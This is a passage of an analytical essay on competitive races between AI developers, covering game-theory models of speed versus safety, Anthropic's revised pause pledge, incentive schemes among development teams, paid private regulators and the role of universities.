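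When more firms share the same total resources, each devotes a larger share to speed, AGI arrives sooner, and the risk of catastrophe rises. Beyond a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though the expected value of achieving AGI has become negative. In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would affect firms outside the market anyway, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

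A simplified example with two firms and invented numbers shows how this can happen. The winner gets 100, and each firm loses 300 in a catastrophe, whether or not it raced. If one firm races, the chance of catastrophe is 20 per cent. If both race, it is 25 per cent, and each is equally likely to win if no catastrophe occurs. The table gives the first firm's expected payoff.

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
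|---|---|---|
| First firm pauses | 0 | −60 |
| First firm races | 20 | −37.5 |

The first firm does better by racing, whatever the rival does. The rival reasons the same way, so both race and each expects to lose 37.5. A law that made both pause would leave each 37.5 better off. Firms could therefore support common limits out of self-interest, and a company that warns about AI while spending billions on it isn't necessarily being dishonest.

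In the full model, firms can slow down by degrees instead of choosing between racing and pausing. If one firm can convincingly commit to a slower and safer approach, its competitors slow down too. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that mergers and limits on resources such as computing power can sometimes help. But when there are few firms, giving each of them more resources may reduce the risk, because they can do more safety work as well as move faster.

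The main assumptions are that being first is enormously valuable and that speed and safety compete for the same resources. The second assumption is less convincing for research that also improves the product, such as training with human feedback, than for a six-month delay to test whether a model can escape human control.

Some models of a race allow a voluntary pause. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose their speed at every moment while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. If their AI systems become more capable than current safety methods can handle, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. Two equally advanced firms can both pause if they are only slightly beyond the safe level, but they race if they are far beyond it. An agreement to slow down may therefore be easier to reach early. Even safety progress almost as fast as the firms' top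 speed doesn't rule out a race in this model.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic had promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards for a more dangerous model. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy and dropped that promise. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new policy relies more on published safety plans and regular risk reports.

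Anthropic argued that if one company paused on its own, the world could become less safe, because developers with weaker protections would continue and set the pace of development, while the paused company would be less able to do safety research on the most advanced models. It also argued that some of the strongest safeguards were too difficult for one company to achieve without help from governments or the rest of the industry.

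This is the reasoning in the right-hand column of the table, where a firm that pauses while its rival races expects to lose 60 instead of 37.5. The exception for a company with a significant lead also fits, since such a company can pause for a while without falling behind. But the argument also favours Anthropic's commercial interests, so outsiders can't tell from the argument alone how much of the decision came from concern about safety rather than revenue.

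The model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues suggests that dropping the pledge might have sped up the race, if a believable commitment makes rivals slow down. But the pledge may never have been believable enough, because Anthropic wrote the policy and could rewrite it, as it eventually did, without paying a fine. A law would have been harder to abandon. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that companies that test for longer can lose customers to less cautious competitors, and finds little evidence on whether voluntary safety measures work in the long term.

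In the release example, keeping a voluntary pledge costs a company more as competitors catch up, while breaking it brings no fine, only a possible loss of reputation. A company can therefore make the pledge sincerely when compliance costs little and withdraw it when the cost rises. Seven months after Anthropic dropped its pledge, its chief executive called for an industry-wide slowdown, which a firm in this position would be expected to prefer.

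### Rewards and punishments

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) examines how competitors could influence each other without a government. In its model, development teams race for a large prize. Teams that skip safety precautions save money and move faster than teams that take them, but may suffer a disaster that wipes out their gains. Teams tend to copy whichever strategy earns more.

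The result depends on the chance of disaster and on how much faster unsafe teams move than safe ones. If unsafe teams move 1.5 times as fast, the model has three ranges for the chance of disaster.

| Chance of disaster for an unsafe team | Better for the teams overall | What most teams do |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe development | Unsafe development |
| 33% to 78% | Safe development | Unsafe development |
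| Above 78% | Safe development | Safe development |

Only the middle range requires intervention. In Han and colleagues' model, safe teams can punish unsafe ones by slowing them down, for example by reporting misconduct or refusing to work with them. Safe teams can also reward one another by sharing knowledge or staff. Punishing or rewarding another team also slows the team that does it.

Punishment reduces unsafe development in the middle range even when it is fairly inefficient. But very effective punishment also suppresses risk-taking in the lowest range, where it would leave the teams better off. Rewards avoid that problem, but they usually work less well in the middle range unless the recipient gains much more than the giver gives up. Safe teams also have an incentive to free-ride, since each does best by accepting help and offering none. Han and colleagues conclude that rewards are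 the safer choice when nobody knows how dangerous a technology is, and that punishments are better when the danger is clearly high.

Their results hardly change if unsafe teams sometimes get caught and lose their earnings for that stage of the race. When the prize is large enough, losing one stage's earnings matters little, and only a loss of speed changes the outcome. A regulator who fines a leading company a small part of its revenue may therefore achieve less than one who delays its next model.

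The model is seriously limited because a disaster in it hurts only the team that took the risk, so "better overall" means better for the teams. If an unsafe AI system could also harm the public, the lowest range would shrink, and some of what Han and colleagues call over-regulation would be sensible caution.

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, add private regulators whom the government pays to inspect AI companies. Good inspectors are expensive, so the chance of catching a breach depends on how the government pays them. If it pays a bounty for each unsafe company, inspectors who are good enough to persuade every company to behave catch nobody and earn nothing, so they stop investing in better tests. Bova and colleagues recommend paying regulators regularly and withholding the money only when they miss unsafe behaviour they should have found.

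A bounty could be especially bad for universities. An inspector paid the same for every breach would have good reason to search public model collections for academics with missing paperwork, because that is much easier than testing whether a company's most advanced model can deceive its supervisors. In the release example, such inspectors would raise *q* more for the laboratory than for the firm.

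### A university in the race

Few universities can afford to compete to build the most capable model, but academics race to publish first. A laboratory that skips a month of safety checks may get all the credit for a result, just as a company that neglects safety may win the whole market. Academics are therefore also tempted to cut corners, though the prize is smaller and a rushed paper usually does less damage than a rushed product.

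*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the pressure to race into impatience, harm that falls on others, and competition with rivals. A professor with a permanent post may be less impatient than a company that has to satisfy investors, but a doctoral student with a year of funding left may be more so. Neither companies nor academics automatically have a reason to count harm to strangers. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms that care about even some of the losses to society find it easier to slow down together. A university would have the same effect only if it cared about those losses, not just about publishing.

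According to UChicago News, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a government-sponsored AI project that puts safety before speed could encourage private competitors to be more careful. A university could run such a project, but its funder would have to reward caution explicitly. If the scientists' careers still depended on publishing first, the project might just add another competitor.

Universities can also change the race from outside by making safety work faster. Suppose academics publish a testing method that leaves unsafe teams only 1.2 times as fast as safe teams, instead of 1.5 times. In the model of Han and colleagues, most teams then choose safety without intervention if the chance of disaster is above about 72 per cent, instead of 78. The method is therefore enough if the chance is 75 per cent, but if it is 50 per cent, most teams still choose to be unsafe, and a rule or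 some other incentive is necessary.

The academics who develop this method may need to release a model that uses it so that companies can check that the method works. If compliance for the release costs the laboratory €0.3 million and the credit is worth only €0.1 million to it, the laboratory will keep the model private. Companies may then never adopt a method that would have made the rule easier for them to follow.
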